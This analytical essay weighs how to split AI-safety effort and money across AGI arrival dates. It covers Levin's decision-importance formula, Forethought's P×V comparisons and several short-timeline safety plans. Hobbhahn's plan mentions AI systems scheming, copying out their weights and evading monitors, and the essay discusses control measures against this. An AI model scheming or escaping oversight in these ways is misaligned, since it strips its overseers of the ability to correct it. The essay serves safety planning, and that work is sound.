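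His remaining reason is psychological. People tend to think about nearby things in practical detail, sometimes called "near mode", and about distant things more abstractly. Someone asking how humans should oversee AI in the 2040s can answer in generalities, but overseeing a model that a company will train next spring requires knowing who reads the logs, how quickly they respond, and whether anyone is on duty at weekends. Greenblatt expected several benefits from thinking in near mode but didn't try to measure them. I think this is the weakest of his reasons for moving money, because a planner can get the same benefit from the readiness test without changing the budget.

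People may also avoid preparing for unlikely early scenarios for fear of looking foolish if nothing happens, a worry Cotton-Barratt raised in 2015. If somebody devotes two decades to a 1% chance, the decision will look silly afterwards 99 times out of 100, even if it was right. That fear is probably weaker now that well-known researchers predict AGI within two years.

### Levin's worked example

In *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) applies the formula to an ordinary career choice, whether to take a two-year master's degree in public policy.

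Levin first replaces the probability that AI gains a particular capability in each period with the share of important decisions that falls in that period, which Levin calls decision importance. The date when AI gains a capability is a poor guide to when effort is most useful, because people make the decisions that shape the outcome over many years before and after that date. They have probably made some already, and they will make others around the time an AI first poses a serious risk of human extinction. If humanity survives, it will also have to decide how to use what AI can do.

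In conversation, Greenblatt endorsed rough figures of 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. These figures imply later dates than his forecast for AI itself, a 25% chance of fully automated research by September 2028.

Levin then adjusts for leverage. Work relevant to the period before 2029 counts three times as much as work on 2029–2036, and work on the period after 2036 counts a third as much. Multiplying each period's share of important decisions by its leverage gives 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.13. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The period before 2029 gets the largest weight, although it has the smallest share of important decisions.

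Little evidence supports the multipliers. Levin took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in the foundation's 2024 staff survey, and said they might be totally wrong. He thought the arguments for larger ratios were about as good as those for smaller ones. Milder multipliers, such as 1.5 for the period before 2029 and two-thirds for the period after 2036, are therefore worth trying.

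| Period | Decision importance | Levin's multiplier | Resulting weight | Milder multiplier | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1.5 | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 2/3 | 28% |

With the milder multipliers, the weights are nearly even, and the period after 2036 narrowly comes first. The years before 2029 still get more weight than their 15% probability, but they no longer dominate. Both sets of multipliers are consistent with Greenblatt's points about neglectedness, aim and risk, which support giving earlier arrival more weight but don't establish how much more.

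The weights also depend on the forecast. Ord's forecast for transformative AI implies roughly a 5% chance before 2029, 40% in 2029–2036 and 55% later. Applying Levin's leverage multipliers changes the weights to about 20%, 55% and 25%. Someone with Ord's timelines can therefore accept Levin's leverage estimates and still give most of the weight to the 2030s and beyond.

In Levin's example, the student would study from January 2027 to December 2028, and would then have 40% more impact each year until the end of 2036, after which the degree would make no difference. Someone planning around a single date might take the end of 2033 as the deadline. Starting work at once would then give seven years of work, and taking the degree first would give five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is also worth seven.

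Adjusting the periods' weights for leverage reverses the choice between starting work immediately and taking the degree. One simple way to score the options is to multiply the work done in each period by the period's weight and add the results. If the weights reflect decision importance alone, starting immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree comes out ahead, as it does in Levin's own calculation. With Levin's leverage-adjusted weights, starting immediately scores 87 and the degree about 60. Starting immediately also scores higher with the milder multipliers, by 72 to 67.

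Given these dates and a 40% boost from the degree, the degree stops being worthwhile on this scoring once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, so even a modest early advantage is enough to justify skipping it. The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the decision, since the degree has no effect by then. If the boost were 70%, the break-even multiplier would be about 2.1, and the choice would depend on whether the reader believed Levin's multiplier or the milder one.

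A master's degree is also a fairly mild bet on AGI arriving later, as Coefficient Giving points out. A student who graduates in 2029 can choose what to work on based on the state of the world at that time. A researcher who spends the same two years on problems specific to a distant AGI has to guess what that AGI will look like, so their work is less well targeted as well as less neglected.

### From weights to a budget

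The right split of money depends on how quickly returns diminish as spending on one scenario increases, so a weight of 44% doesn't necessarily mean 44% of the money.

If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of spending on a scenario does the same amount of good. The funder then wants to maximise the sum of *w*ᵢ log *x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is the amount spent on scenario *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. An extra dollar on that scenario adds *w*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ, so the funder should move money towards scenarios where this figure is higher until it is equal for all of them. That happens exactly when each scenario's share of the budget equals its weight. On Levin's weights, the funder would split a $10 million budget into $4.4 million for work that matters before 2029, $2.4 million for 2029–2032, $1.9 million for 2033–2036 and $1.3 million for the years after that.

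If returns are constant, the millionth dollar does as much good as the first. Each dollar spent on a scenario adds *w*ᵢ, so the best plan puts everything into the scenario with the largest *w*ᵢ. On Levin's weights, all $10 million would go to the period before 2029. With the milder multipliers, all of it would go to the period after 2036. A change in guesses that nobody can settle would therefore shift the entire budget from one period to the other, while under logarithmic returns the same change moves the early share from 44% to 24%.

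Between the two, the scenario with the most weight gets the largest share of the budget, but the others still get some. For example, if the value of spending grows with its square root, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, and the early period gets about 63%.

Logarithmic returns seem closer to the truth for the field as a whole, because the best projects and people in any one area run out. Constant returns are a better approximation for one person or a small donor, whose contribution is too small to use up the good opportunities. This fits Ord's view in Wiblin's interview that the community should cover every plausible timeframe, but each person doesn't need to hedge. He warns against treating one horizon as certain and letting everybody else make the same bet.

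Using Levin's weights as field-wide shares counts neglectedness twice if the planner also assumes logarithmic returns for the whole field. Part of the multiplier of 3 reflects how few people are working on early arrival, but logarithmic returns already account for this by making the first dollars spent on a scenario worth more than later ones. If the rest of the multiplier still favours early arrival, the right share for the field lies between the unweighted 15% and Levin's 44%. Levin wasn't sure that the field's current allocation was far from what his weights implied. If the two are close, the weights give no reason to move more money in either direction.

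The timing of income, however, favours spending on early arrival first. Suppose a funder receives $10 million a year and gives equal weight to AGI arriving after five years and after ten. With logarithmic returns, the funder should spend all of its income from the first five years on early arrival. If AGI hasn't come by then, the next $50 million can go to the later scenario, so that each receives the same amount. On this reasoning, the share of today's spending that goes to early arrival should be even larger than the weight given to it.

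This argument applies only to preparations that can wait. Delaney makes an exception for things like community building, which people can't rush at the end because each stage depends on the one before. Money spent now on later scenarios should therefore go mainly to projects that need many years. Someone certain of early arrival would cancel those projects, but the formula doesn't support that, because more than half of the weight falls after 2028 even on Levin's own numbers.

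### Why leverage falls again as the date gets close

Leverage depends both on how neglected the work is and on whether it can produce something before AGI arrives. Neglectedness alone suggests that leverage keeps rising as AGI gets closer, because other people have less time left to contribute. That would give enormous weight to AGI arriving tomorrow, but almost nobody can build anything useful in a day.

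The table below uses invented figures to show how the two effects combine. It starts with a guess at the share of useful safety projects that people could finish in the time available. Dividing that share by the total work done gives the leverage of an extra hour, shown relative to its leverage if AGI arrives in ten years. The third column counts only future work. The last column is more realistic because it adds past work equal to three years at today's pace, and it assumes no growth.

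| Time until AGI | Useful projects people could finish | Leverage, future work only | Leverage, counting past work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| One month | 2% | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Six months | 20% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| One year | 45% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Two years | 70% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Five years | 90% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Ten years | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Leverage is highest if AGI arrives in about one year, counting only future work, or in about two years, counting past work too. Different guesses about how long projects take would move the peak, but it will still exist as long as most useful projects need some minimum time to finish, and they do. For example, a company has to hire people before they can run a monitoring system, and a legislature has to draft a bill before passing it.

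Forethought reaches a similar view through a different argument. It thinks that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the safety community will probably be unable to spend most of its money effectively before then. It also thinks work on preventing AI takeover has the most leverage if timelines are two to ten years, with the peak nearer two years for researchers who can start immediately and nearer ten for funders. Forethought's estimate of leverage in early scenarios is lower than Greenblatt's, but both can agree that leverage is close to zero if AGI arrives tomorrow.

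Levin's multiplier of 3 must be an average, because it covers everything from next month to the end of 2028. If leverage over the next few weeks is close to zero, then either the later part of the period has a multiplier above 3 or the average is too high. A planner who accepts the 3 should put most of the extra weight on late 2027 and 2028, when there will have been time to finish some work.

Ord gives an example of how to plan for a danger that may come too soon to build defenses against. Experts disagree about whether a volcano near a town will erupt within a year or after ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. It should also start on the earthworks, because the eruption may be ten years away. Preparing for the early eruption is cheap, and spending the town's whole budget on evacuation would be foolish.

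The peak also comes at different times for different people. Someone who writes the internal safety rules at an AI company may be able to change what happens within weeks, while a student who hasn't yet chosen a degree has almost no leverage before 2029. Delaney suggests that, averaged over everyone, the field should perhaps plan for AGI arriving around the 30th percentile of its forecasts, the date by which it thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. That date is in early 2029 on Greenblatt's spring forecast for automated research and around 2033 on Ord's forecast for transformative AI.

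## When do later scenarios offer more leverage?

The case for early weighting mostly concerns how much a given effort can lower the chance of AI takeover. It leaves out how good the future would be if people avoided takeover, which may depend a lot on when AGI arrives. In January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought tried to include this in the comparison. They called their work a rough note and said they had limited confidence in its methods and conclusions, though their reasoning is more convincing than their numerical estimates.

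### Three dates for automated research

MacAskill and Taylor compared worlds in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The 2027 world would look much like today's. Governments and most industries outside software would have made little use of AI, and no binding international agreement on transformative AI would exist. Better software would probably drive a fast takeoff, which would raise the chance that one company or government gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can resist it. People would have little time to use controlled, human-level AI systems for safety work before far more capable ones appeared.

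By 2035, AI at about the current level would have had most of a decade to spread. Officials and companies would be used to it and would have seen some of its harms, such as AI-generated propaganda and a higher risk of engineered pandemics. Progress might have stalled for a while, and today's leading companies might have fallen behind. In the 2045 scenario, the safety community would have had twenty more years to build up money and understanding, but it might struggle to spend the money well if the field had become crowded or the important work had moved to China.

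Takeoff will probably be slower the later it comes. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. The software feedback loop runs fastest and companies will probably automate it first, so an early takeoff would rely on it. Also, if improvements in AI turn out to be hard to find, AGI will arrive later and take off more slowly. A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and lets them use AI labour to work out a response.

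### Why each kind of effort needs two factors

MacAskill and Taylor scored a future in which AI has taken over as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. If *P* is the chance of avoiding takeover and *V* is the expected value of the future once people have avoided it, then

expected value of the future = *P* × *V*

Someone can raise *P*, for example by making AI systems easier to monitor, or raise *V*, for example by making it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help. A change in one is worth more when the other is high:

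value of reducing takeover risk = (increase in *P*) × *V*

value of improving the future = *P* × (increase in *V*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 70% chance of avoiding takeover if AGI comes early and an 85% chance if it comes in the 2030s. *V* is 0.20 in the early case and 0.30 in the later one. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 early and 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 later, so early work would have to cut the risk by 1.5 points to do as much good. A planner who compared only the sizes of the risk reductions would miss this difference. Raising *V* by 0.01 is worth 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.0070 early and 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0085 later.

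Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) had already introduced the same product, with the factors named Surviving and Flourishing. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* uses it to argue that Flourishing gets too little attention. In its example, people have an 80% chance of surviving and can then expect a future worth 10% of the best one. Removing all the risk raises the expected value from 0.08 to 0.10, and so does improving the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best one. Reaching the best future in every surviving case would add 0.72, which is 36 times as much as removing the risk. These figures measure the size of the two problems, but they don't show that anybody knows how to make the far future a quarter better. Work on takeover at least has methods that people can test on existing systems.

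### Two sets of guesses

To compare dates, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated *V* for all three worlds. They set a demanding standard, treating *V* as the chance of reaching a near-best future, and assumed that any of four failures within the next century would make such a future very unlikely. Fewer than twenty people might end up controlling almost everything. A war or an engineered pandemic might end or badly damage civilisation. Too few of the people with power might have values that would lead to a good future, even after careful reflection. Or people might have such values and still go wrong, by fixing their views too early or failing to strike bargains with those who disagree. Each guessed the chance of avoiding each failure, assuming people had avoided takeover and the failures above it in the table, and multiplied the four chances.

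| Chance of avoiding | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Too few people in power with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
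| Value of the future (*V*) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 times as much in the 2035 world as in the 2027 world. By MacAskill's, it is worth 0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54 times as much. Someone choosing between the two dates should therefore aim at 2027 only if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there than in 2035, or 54% more by MacAskill's figures. Aiming at 2045 instead of 2035 would require a risk reduction 93% larger by Taylor's figures, or 58% larger by MacAskill's. Taylor's four factors for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which lowers the 93% to about 75% but doesn't change the order of the dates.

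MacAskill's estimates of *V* are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks only a narrow range of starting values would be good enough. This gap doesn't affect the comparison between dates, which depends on ratios, but it matters a great deal for choosing between takeover work and work on the quality of the future, because a lower *V* leaves more room for improvement.

Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the last two failures, whose estimates are the least certain in the table. Taylor called hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unsure about reflection and bargaining. If both failures were equally likely in 2027 and 2035, the later world would be only 4% better on Taylor's figures and 6% better on MacAskill's. The advantage would be just as small for a reader content with any future that escapes dictatorship and disaster. The 29% and 54% therefore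 come mostly from aiming for a near-best future.

### What China and concentrated power do to the numbers

Taylor's estimate of the risk of concentrated power combines a US risk that falls in later scenarios with a Chinese risk that rises. The chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage falls from 85% in the 2027 world to 55% in the 2035 world and 35% in the 2045 world. If it gains one, the chance of a coup there falls from 22% to 10% to 7%, because a slower takeoff gives people time to notice and resist. China's chance of a decisive advantage rises from 10% to 30% to 50%, and Taylor thinks a Chinese victory would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. MacAskill also used about half for China, and 10–20% for the United States.

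Multiplied out, these give about 19 percentage points of risk from an American coup and about 5 from China in 2027. By 2045 the American risk falls to about 2.5 points and the Chinese risk rises to 25. The year 2035 comes out best because it falls between the periods when each risk is highest.

The result depends on both assumptions. If the American coup risk in 2027 were 10% instead of 22%, the advantage of 2035 on Taylor's figures would fall from 29% to about 15%. If concentration followed a Chinese victory only a quarter of the time, the advantage of 2035 would rise to about 37%. Neither alternative is far-fetched, since nobody has seen a country gain this kind of advantage over others.

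Forethought's researchers admit most of this. Before doing the exercise, they expected the longest timelines to have the best futures because the short ones seemed chaotic. They hadn't fully appreciated how much the chance of a Chinese lead would count against waiting. They added that a slightly different model, or "creating these estimates on a different day", could easily have ranked the 2027 world first. The two sets of estimates are also not fully independent, because the estimators worked together and MacAskill took at least one of his considerations from Taylor. The researchers regard the need to multiply by *V* as the main lesson, and it doesn't depend on any of the guesses.

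### Who should aim at which date

An experienced safety researcher who can start work this week might easily reduce takeover risk twice as much in an early scenario as in a later one, which more than makes up for a handicap of 29% or 54%. MacAskill and Taylor therefore think such people should focus on short timelines when they work on takeover risk. If AI companies automate research soon, the field will be short of skilled people, and there won't be time to train many more.

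Money is less useful in an early scenario because the field couldn't spend most of it in time. A later, slower takeoff might include a long period in which employers could pay for thousands of controlled AI researchers without recruiting or training anyone. Forethought therefore advises funders to focus on 2035. The case for that advice has probably become stronger since January, because the 2027 scenario is now at most a little over a year away and a new grant has half as long to produce anything as it did then.

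The correction changes the result of the formula in the previous section only modestly. Levin's multipliers gave the years before 2029 a weight of 44%. If those multipliers measured only the size of the risk reduction, a planner could divide the early multiplier by Taylor's 1.29 or MacAskill's 1.54, and reduce the multiplier for the years after 2036 using their figures for 2045. The early weight would then fall to about 40% with Taylor's figures or 35% with MacAskill's. Much of the work on takeover still favours early scenarios after this adjustment.

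Work on the quality of the future is different because its value depends on *P*, the chance of avoiding takeover. *P* is probably higher on longer timelines, since more people will have worked on the problem and takeoff will probably be slower. MacAskill and Taylor see one good reason to doubt this, which is that today's systems absorb a detailed understanding of human values from human writing, and a later technique might lose that advantage. They couldn't tell whether a given effort would improve *V* more early or late, so their recommendation to aim at dates such as 2045 depends mainly on *P*.

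A higher *P* is by itself a fairly weak reason to focus on later scenarios. If takeover risk is 30% in an early scenario and 10% in a late one, *P* rises from 0.70 to 0.90, a factor of only 1.29. It would still be better to aim an effort at the early scenario if it would improve the future by a third more there. That might well be the case, because many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies and would have far less access to a government project or a Chinese one. If the early risk were 80%, the factor would be 4.5, so the argument for later scenarios is strongest for people who are very pessimistic about short timelines.

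MacAskill and Taylor count preventing coups as work on the quality of the future, which would favor focusing on later scenarios. But on Taylor's numbers, an American coup is more than seven times as likely in the 2027 world as in the 2045 world, so there is much more risk for this work to reduce in early scenarios. Later scenarios better suit efforts like improving moral and political thought, which take decades and which a rushed takeoff would leave no time to use.

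In a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Greenblatt said he sympathized most with this objection to early weighting. He was unconvinced that so much effort should go to the quality of the future, or that such work has more leverage later, but he was very unsure about both. Ord is more confident that later dates are neglected. When *Propose a debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) asked effective altruists for suggestions, Ord replied that their current effort on early arrival was "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet".

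### Growing before spending

Another argument for later scenarios is that people have more time to build up resources before using them. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* made this case when human-level AI seemed 25 to 35 years away. Ord thought specific research done that early could well be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it is hard to foresee what will be needed. Work that attracts more people or corrects the direction of the whole effort could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early. One hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later.

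He added that people benefit for longer from skills and education they acquire early, and that some research has to happen in sequence, so adding staff at the end can't make up for starting late. He was least certain of this last consideration. He advised concentrating on growth and direction for the following decade and turning to specific research afterwards.

That decade ended in 2024. Growth also needs time to compound. A field growing 25% a year becomes about 15 times as large in twelve years, roughly the time left until Ord's current median date for AGI, but only 1.6 times as large in two. Ord's argument remains sound for a planner who expects AGI in the late 2030s, but it has little force for one who expects it in 2028.

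Cotton-Barratt turned the growth argument into the second of his two 2015 calculations, the one that favoured late arrival by about one and a half times. It assumes that the work done on each problem grows exponentially, and that new work attracts more work in proportion. An effort that makes the total 1% larger today then leaves it 1% larger at the deadline. With logarithmic returns, the gain is

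log(1.01*x*) − log(*x*) = log(1.01)

whatever the total *x* has become by then. The gain is the same whether the deadline is near or far, so early work loses the advantage it gets from a short deadline. Late arrival comes out ahead because the Oxford researchers thought it much more likely. Cotton-Barratt warned that growth will probably level off at some point, and that assuming otherwise flatters the later problem. He treated his two calculations as opposite extremes with the truth somewhere between them, and concluded that work aimed at late arrival earns most of its value by drawing in other people.

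### How fast to spend

Those models compare one hour of work with another. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how quickly a funder should use up a fortune. They imagined a single funder controlling all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and the rest earns a return. Research and influence combine into a level of preparedness. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

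*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) *Q*(*t*) *e*^(−*dt*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well given how prepared people are by then. The last term discounts later years because another catastrophe might come first. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so preparation raises it a little at first, a lot in the middle, and a little again at the end.

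They concluded that funders should spend 5% to 35% of their capital each year in the 2020s, when the actual rate was at most 3%. The highest rate applied when the median date for AGI was 2030 and safety was hard. With a 2040 median and medium difficulty, the best rate was about 12%. They assumed that capital would initially grow by about 20% a year, so a funder could spend 12% and still end the year with more money.

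Saving for later was the better choice only in unusual cases. The funder had to start on the flat lower part of the S-curve and have a real prospect of reaching the steep part within a few decades, and influence had to either stay affordable or not matter much. A funder with a tenth of the assumed $4 billion also did better by waiting until there was enough money to reach the steep part. The model therefore gives small funds some reason to wait, but gives a large funder who expects AGI soon very little reason to save in case it comes late.

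The inputs were rough. The model has about 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook reported having spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Of the $32.3 billion in wealth in the calculation, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. The collapse discredits the particular schedule and also shows what can happen to money that a funder plans to spend later.

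*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* uses a simpler model that recommends spending 5% a year if AGI is a decade away and nothing for fifty years if the median is a century away. Cook and Corlouer's model recommends 25–35% for a median eight years away. Both recommend spending faster when AGI is closer, but their rates for AGI eight to ten years away differ by a factor of at least five. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, by the simpler model's author, includes the blunt caveat "If this model is correct. Which it's not."

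### Waiting for AI workers

In the summer of 2026 MacAskill argued for much more patience. Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* argues that large donors should keep most of their money until AI systems can fully replace human workers. An organisation could then grow without slow hiring, and a donor could buy far more useful work. In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give only about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. He made exceptions for opportunities that already look good, worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and for spending that would let donors give more, and better, later.

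The funding platform Manifund thought the figure should be 30–50%. Its reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, points out that other future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all funding. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, the gift is $10 billion, but the $100 billion a year that others were waiting to give has also grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. The donor's share has fallen from half to about 1%.

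If saved money grows by a factor *R* while everybody's total giving grows by a factor *G*, and returns are logarithmic, then waiting multiplies the value of a dollar by *R* / *G*. In Manifund's example that is 10 / 500, or a fiftieth. With logarithmic returns, cheap AI labour doesn't strengthen the case for waiting, because it makes every donor's money go further by the same proportion and leaves each donor's share of the total unchanged. MacAskill's argument requires returns to diminish more slowly once AI can do the work. They might, since a shortage of good people to hire is one of the main reasons they diminish now.

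Manifund also objected that by the time AI systems can run a foundation, people may already have lost most of their influence over what happens. Donors who expect a fast takeoff with a serious risk of misalignment should find this persuasive. As one commenter on the reply observed, MacAskill's approach makes more sense for a donor who worries less about survival and thinks that very few of the futures in which humanity survives are close to the best. Even that donor has a reason to start giving now, because new organisations take years to find out what they are good at and large donors need practice at judging them.

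## What would have to be in place if AGI arrived now?

A planner who gives early arrival extra weight still has to decide what to prioritize. The readiness test can help, but only if the planner has a standard for judging today's safeguards. Several people have written plans for AGI that arrives within a few years, in a world with much the same companies and laws as today's. Most of them wrote in 2024 or 2025 with 2027 or 2030 in mind, so those dates are now close. Their plans overlap enough to yield a list of requirements, though they differ widely in how demanding those requirements are.

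### The least a company could get away with

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* in January 2025. He imagined a company telling him that it fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out whatever plan he gave it, as long as the plan didn't cause more than three months' delay. He defined AGI as an AI that could replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of capability. His median forecast was that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers a year after AGI.

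He made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about everything else. Researchers would make no major breakthrough in alignment and would have only better versions of existing tools. Governments would pass no major new laws and sign no major treaties, and nobody would be willing to stop racing.

Under those conditions, Hobbhahn thought a company had to achieve at least two things. One was to secure its model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. If someone steals the weights, or the model copies itself out, nobody can ensure that any other safety measure is still in use. He set the minimum at level 4 of the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale. A company at level 4 can withstand a capable state's routine operations, and one at level 5 can withstand its top-priority operations.

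His other minimum was that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, must not be scheming successfully. A scheming system pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate. The company could meet this minimum by building a system that doesn't scheme, or by catching the schemes of one that does. That system might then do a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, and the company would use the results to make the next system safe.

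This makes the three-month limit more reasonable, because at a century of research per year, three months amounts to about 25 years of research. The gain depends on the company giving its automated researchers safety work during those months, and on that work not having to wait for slow experiments.

Hobbhahn sorted the work into two layers and thought catastrophe was very likely without the first. That layer starts with continuing to build models that reason in text people can read and that honestly reflects why the models act as they do. He would accept models that cost twice as much to run in ordinary use, and five times as much when the stakes are high, to preserve this. If the reasoning stays readable, the main defence is to monitor it closely, along with the model's actions. If it doesn't, the main defence is control, meaning measures that limit the damage even if the model is scheming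 and its reasoning shows no sign of it. Each is the backup for the other. The first layer also includes security, a much better understanding of how scheming develops, and tests of whether the defences work.

The second layer contains better alignment training, continued basic research, openness about the company's safety reasoning, and a culture of caution that he thought might exist today only in militaries. Even together, the two layers were a minimal plan, which he compared to asking whether a car could at least have brakes before discussing seatbelts.

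One reader thought Hobbhahn had overstated the case for the first layer. The reader argued that if the first research system reasoned readably and the company monitored it, the system very probably wouldn't get away with scheming, even with no second line of defence. Hobbhahn agreed that he should have put it differently, and said he meant that leaving out one of these measures would push the risk above what he thought humanity should accept, even if catastrophe was far from certain.

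Whether the world passes the readiness test depends on how much risk a planner will tolerate, and plans rarely include a number. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave one for the approach he described in a 2023 talk, which was to align transformative AI with methods close to the existing ones. He later put the chance of takeover at 10–20% if companies followed that sort of plan within ten years, called this totally unacceptable, and regretted having sounded relaxed about it. He thought people worried about takeover should perhaps try to coordinate to bring the risk down to about 1%. A company could do everything on a list like Hobbhahn's and still leave the risk ten times higher than that.

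### When to change course

Hobbhahn's plan mostly covers the period up to the first trustworthy automated researcher. Josh Clymer's plan for extreme AI risks, published the same month, also covers what a company should do afterwards. It follows an imaginary responsible developer called Magma, the name Karnofsky used in his nearcast. Magma scales up quickly until its AI systems are meaningfully speeding up its own software research. Until then, it spends most of its safety resources on warning others about the risks, preparing to get safety research out of its AI systems, and building extreme security.

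After that point, Magma can aim at three outcomes. It could develop AI agents that it has good reason to trust and let them replace its human researchers. It could help bring about a long pause that other developers join. If it can do neither, it could give up its place at the frontier in a way that puts pressure on everyone else. The choice depends on conditions Magma can check, such as whether its agents have earned that trust and whether its rivals would stop too. This makes the plan more useful than a schedule of dates for someone with uncertain timelines.

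Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, used similar stages in his 2024 checklist, which he called a personal best guess and not a company commitment. In the first stage, the company prepares. In the second, it has AI that could do any remote job and uses it to do the remaining safety research. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman. Bowman listed no tasks for this stage because he expected the company to have made its most important decisions by then.

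Bowman thought a company could tolerate some risk of misalignment in the first research systems, because it wouldn't trust them with the most serious decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour in time. But before moving on to superhuman systems, it would need to have solved the core alignment problem "fully, perfectly", or something almost as hard, such as corrigibility, which means that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown.

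One person who replied at length found the end of this plan too vague. They wanted a company to aim for AI that was good enough to replace top human experts, but preferably no smarter, and trustworthy enough for people to defer to on questions they couldn't check. They thought the world should then wait, perhaps for five years or more, before anyone built vastly superhuman AI. On this view, a company needs to decide where to stop as well as how to continue.

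Nikola Jurkovic's list of unmet prerequisites, written at the end of 2024, separated the stages by date. He expected people to do most of the research at AI companies through 2026 and AI agents to do most of it from 2027. He thought the main job before the switch was to find safe ways of delegating research to AI. Afterwards, the outcome would depend on how the companies directed their agents, and he saw no public plan for which problems they would assign. He also wanted commitments on computing power, because a company might give safety anywhere from 0.1% to 25% of its total.

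Jurkovic's prerequisites included a way of surviving the tensions that rapid AI progress would cause, which technical plans tend to leave out. He put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at about 15%, mostly because of those tensions.

### Safeguards that are ready at any time

Hobbhahn and Jurkovic planned around a particular year, while Google DeepMind's researchers left the year open and derived their "anytime" approach from five assumptions about how AI will develop.

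The first assumption is that progress will keep coming from learning and search run on ever more computing power. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have doubled its effectiveness roughly every eight months. Together, these trends increase effective computation about elevenfold a year. Shah and colleagues found it plausible that both would last another five years. If so, safety methods designed for today's training process will probably still apply when AGI arrives.

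They also assume that AI won't stop improving at human level, so human overseers will eventually need AI's help to judge its output. They favour methods that are ready now because they assume that AGI could arrive by 2030 and that automated research creates a feedback loop.

The last assumption, approximate continuity, is that capabilities don't leap far ahead when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This makes the approach workable because a developer can test its safeguards on current models, see where they begin to fail, and repair them for the next few steps. Progress per calendar year could still be very fast, since the inputs themselves might grow explosively.

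That exception worried Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, a 2025 podcast interview with a co-author who worked mainly on the assumptions. Filan asked how people could keep testing and repairing if each step took only days. Albanie answered that the company would keep measuring how far ahead its current safeguards would work, and would repeat its checks at shorter and shorter intervals. He said that if it could no longer do them in time, it would have to stop.

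Suppose, for illustration, that a set of safeguards is adequate for six months of progress at today's pace, and that the company needs 30 days to test and replace it. If research runs three times as fast, that progress takes 60 days, which leaves 30 to spare. At six times today's pace, no time is left. If research runs faster still, the company must either halt or let AI systems do much of the checking. Albanie accepted that in a fast takeoff the plan would depend heavily on AI systems doing the safety research.

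He also explained why DeepMind didn't just make automating safety research its goal, as Bowman's checklist comes close to doing. Longer timelines are plausible too, so the company keeps a mixed portfolio, including work that would make little sense if AGI came very soon. If progress speeds up, it narrows the portfolio towards automating safety research.

DeepMind's researchers propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intend. This requires reliable judgments of the model's behaviour, which the researchers propose to get through a method they call amplified oversight. The method is meant to give feedback as good as that of a person who understood every reason behind the model's output and had unlimited time to think. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Developers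 then train the model on this feedback and search for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly.

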